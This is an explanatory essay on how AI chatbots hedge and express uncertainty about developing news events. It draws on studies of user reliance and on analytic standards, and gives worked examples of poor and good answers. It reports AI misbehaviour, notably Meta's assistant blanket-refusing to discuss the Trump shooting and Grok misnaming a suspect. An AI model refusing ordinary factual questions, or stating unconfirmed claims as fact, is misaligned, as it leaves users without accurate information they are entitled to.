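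The low uncertainty scores are partly due to the test's design. Even in the most uncertain cases, the predictions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, which gave little reason to choose "completely uncertain". The scoring also penalized unused phrases, and a different measure of uncertainty raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57. But the models' tendency toward moderate phrases resembles what NIU saw in human analysts, which is another reason to describe the evidence instead of choosing a label for it.

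A model's hedges might still be informative if it used each one consistently in its own way. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026). They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the question again several times and counting how often the new answers contradicted it. Hedges such as "I think" matched a fairly steady level of confidence within one kind of task, but less so across tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings of the phrases on different tasks was 0.86. Excluding sentences with no hedge lowered it to 0.39, so whether a model hedges is more informative than which hedge it picks.

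A developer could have ordinary software, rather than the model, choose the hedge. The system would first estimate a probability, using the methods in the discussion of calibration, and the software would then convert it to a phrase from a fixed scale.

### How people respond to hedged answers

Wording can strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those with "I am certain it's". Oddly, the figure for "I'm fairly sure it's" was 68%, well above "pretty sure". Most of the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase was tested on only about 25 answers, so small differences mean little.

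Hedging can also improve people's decisions. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found in *I'm Not Sure, But* that expressions of uncertainty, particularly in the first person, made people rely less on wrong medical answers and get more questions right.

But misplaced hedges can make people doubt correct answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges in a task people did with an AI system. When researchers hedged only the system's wrong answers, people accepted 34% of those answers instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct answers did not change significantly. When the system chose which answers to hedge, 13 of its 42 hedges were on correct answers, and people's acceptance of those answers dropped from 87% to 49%. A chatbot that hedges every sentence about a developing event would probably make people doubt the established facts as well as the unconfirmed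 claims.

Confidence labels seem to matter less than phrasing. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American chatbot users one answer each, about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Users who saw a sign of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a sign of low confidence. Confident errors reduced trust the most once users learned the truth.

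In interviews for the same study, some people took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that the AI had already checked it. "There's about an 80% chance that country A fired it" is better than "I'm 80% confident" because it makes clear what the number refers to.

More detailed displays of uncertainty can backfire. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions and AI answers. Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking the uncertainty of each reasoning step made them check less elsewhere. Neither reliably improved their accuracy.

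None of these experiments used breaking news, where people may already have a side.

### Wordings that mislead

Readers who see the word "disputed" learn that people disagree, but not what evidence either side has. On March 9, "responsibility for the Minab strike is disputed" would have been true, but many readers would have taken it to mean that the odds were about even, when the physical evidence pointed to the United States and the other side had only a president's remarks. An AI can avoid this false balance by saying who disputes the claim and what they offer in support. "Disputed" is fairer for the al-Ahli explosion, because investigators disagree about the physical evidence.

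An AI should drop "allegedly" once a fact is established. "Federal agents allegedly shot Alex Pretti" casts doubt on a shooting that the agents' own agency reported to Congress. The AI should hedge only about whether the agents committed a crime, which is a separate question.

Saying there are "no credible reports" of an event implies that the system searched and judged what it found. If it hasn't searched, it should do so, or at least say that it hasn't. After searching, it can say when and where it looked, as in "I checked English and Arabic news sites at 10:05 and found nothing, but the explosion was only ten minutes ago."

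Passive verbs can hide who acted. "Shots were fired and a man died" protects the people who fired by leaving them out, though it may sound neutral. "Federal agents shot and killed Pretti" identifies them without accusing them of a crime. If nobody knows who acted, the AI should say so: "A missile hit the customs house, and nobody has established who fired it."

Chatbots can also overstate a claim by dropping the attribution from a headline. The first New York Times headline about the al-Ahli hospital explosion ended with "Palestinians Say", and a chatbot that shortened it to "an Israeli strike killed hundreds" would have stated an accusation as fact. The risk is greatest when a model answers from a search excerpt without opening the article, where the qualifications usually are.

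### Refusing to answer

After a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a campaign rally in Pennsylvania in July 2024, Meta's AI assistant refused to discuss the shooting. Joel Kaplan, Meta's vice president for global policy, explained in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* that the company had programmed the assistant to give a generic reply instead of incorrect information. The shooting had happened after the assistant was trained, and conflicting reports and conspiracy theories were circulating. Kaplan admitted that Meta should have updated the replies sooner. In a small number of cases, the assistant answered anyway, sometimes claiming that the shooting hadn't happened. Kaplan denied political bias but said he understood why people suspected it.

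The refusal was defensible for a few hours, given how badly the assistant did when it answered. But the assistant withheld even the one fact that was certain almost immediately, that someone had shot at Trump. Not knowing the gunman's motive was no reason to stay silent about the attack.

Hedging too little can be worse than hedging too much. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a test in which ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged only 7.5% of its responses and never declined a question.

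Most developers now let their chatbots search and answer, though Google still withholds its AI summaries for some breaking news. Search makes a blanket refusal harder to justify, since a system can usually report at least what happened and where. Refusing whenever the facts are contested would also let a government block an answer by issuing a denial.

It is better to decline only part of a question, for example by withholding an unconfirmed name: "Police haven't named a suspect. Names are circulating online, but I won't repeat them because I can't find confirmation for any of them." With such an answer, Grok could have told users about the shooting of Charlie Kirk without wrongly naming Michael Mallinson as the killer.

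### A poor answer and a good one

A good answer about a developing event gives the most probable reading and how strong it is. It also states when it was written, what is established, what each party says and what supports it, and what would change the conclusion. The most probable reading should usually come first, since ICD 203 tells analysts to put their main message up front.

Suppose it is two in the afternoon in the port city. A newsroom has matched videos of the damage to the customs house. Nobody has yet traced the clip of the missile to its first upload. A user asks who fired the missile, and a chatbot gives this poor answer:

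> A building was hit in the port this morning in an alleged missile attack. Responsibility is disputed, and there are no credible reports confirming who was behind it. The situation is still developing.

A good short answer would be:

> Country A probably fired it (about an 80% chance, as of 2 pm). In a clip that nobody has fully checked yet, the missile looks like a type only A is known to use. A denies firing it but has released no evidence. Photographs of the debris could confirm or rule out A.

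The good answer first addresses what the user asked, and its number shows how strong "probably" is. It drops "alleged" because the attack is established, and "no credible reports" because there is a relevant clip, even if nobody has fully checked it. It replaces "disputed" with the clip and A's denial, so the user can see that only one side has offered evidence and that this evidence is still weak. It replaces "still developing" with the time and the debris, so the user knows how old the answer is and what to look for next.

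Longer answers have room for more mistakes:

> The port attack is complex and the situation is changing fast. Multiple outlets report that video proves Country A struck the customs house, killing 40 people. Country A strongly denies any involvement, and each side blames the other. Misinformation is common during conflicts and the truth may never be fully known, so I suggest checking trusted news sources.

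A good long answer would be:

> Country A probably fired the missile (about an 80% chance, as of 2 pm local time). The missile hit the customs house at about 8 am, and a newsroom has matched several videos of the damage to the building. The main evidence against A is a clip in which the missile looks like a type only A is known to use. I haven't examined the clip myself, and nobody has traced it to its first upload. The port's government also blames A. Ten outlets have repeated that, but they all cite the same ministry statement. A says it fired nothing today, but it has released no launch records. The ministry says 14 people died, and the city's main hospital has confirmed nine deaths. I found nothing that shows whether A meant to hit the building. Debris from another type of missile, or a copy of the clip from before today, would make it much less likely that A fired the missile. This morning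 I said there was too little evidence to name anyone, and I've changed my answer because of the clip.

The poor version is too certain and too vague. "Video proves" comes from a headline, and "multiple outlets" makes one ministry's claim look independently confirmed. The good version describes what the clip shows, states that the system hasn't examined it, and traces the ten reports to one statement. It also replaces "strongly denied" with what A said, since forceful language adds no evidence.

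The toll of 40 came from an unsourced report, so the good version gives two figures and states where each came from. It treats intent separately because the clip can't show it. It also replaces the general warning about misinformation with an explanation of which discovery would weaken the case against A. The last two sentences explain a change of mind, as ICD 203 requires analysts to do when they revise a published judgment.

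### Too long or too cautious?

Long answers can be hard to use even when every hedge is right. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that readers of a long response still have to work out which uncertain parts matter and what to do about them. A chatbot should therefore give a short answer by default and details on request. The good short answer above is only 20 words longer than the poor one but far more informative. If a user wants a single word, the chatbot can honestly say "probably."

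An AI can be cautious and still commit to a judgment. ICD 203 tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". An AI takes that risk when it says a claim is 80% likely to be true, but not when it says "The truth may never be fully known", which would fit almost any event.

A better objection to a figure like "80%" is that it looks more precise than the evidence allows. Writing "about 80%" helps, as does giving a range such as 70–90% when the estimate is rough. Without a number, the answer would look less precise, but readers would supply their own numbers, which can differ widely.

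Kent heard another objection from colleagues he called "poets", who thought that many readers would never notice careful distinctions between phrases. He admitted that they had a point. Developers can test this by showing a few hundred people an answer about whether country A fired the missile and asking what probability they think the wording means. If most say 50% when the system meant 80%, the wording needs to change.
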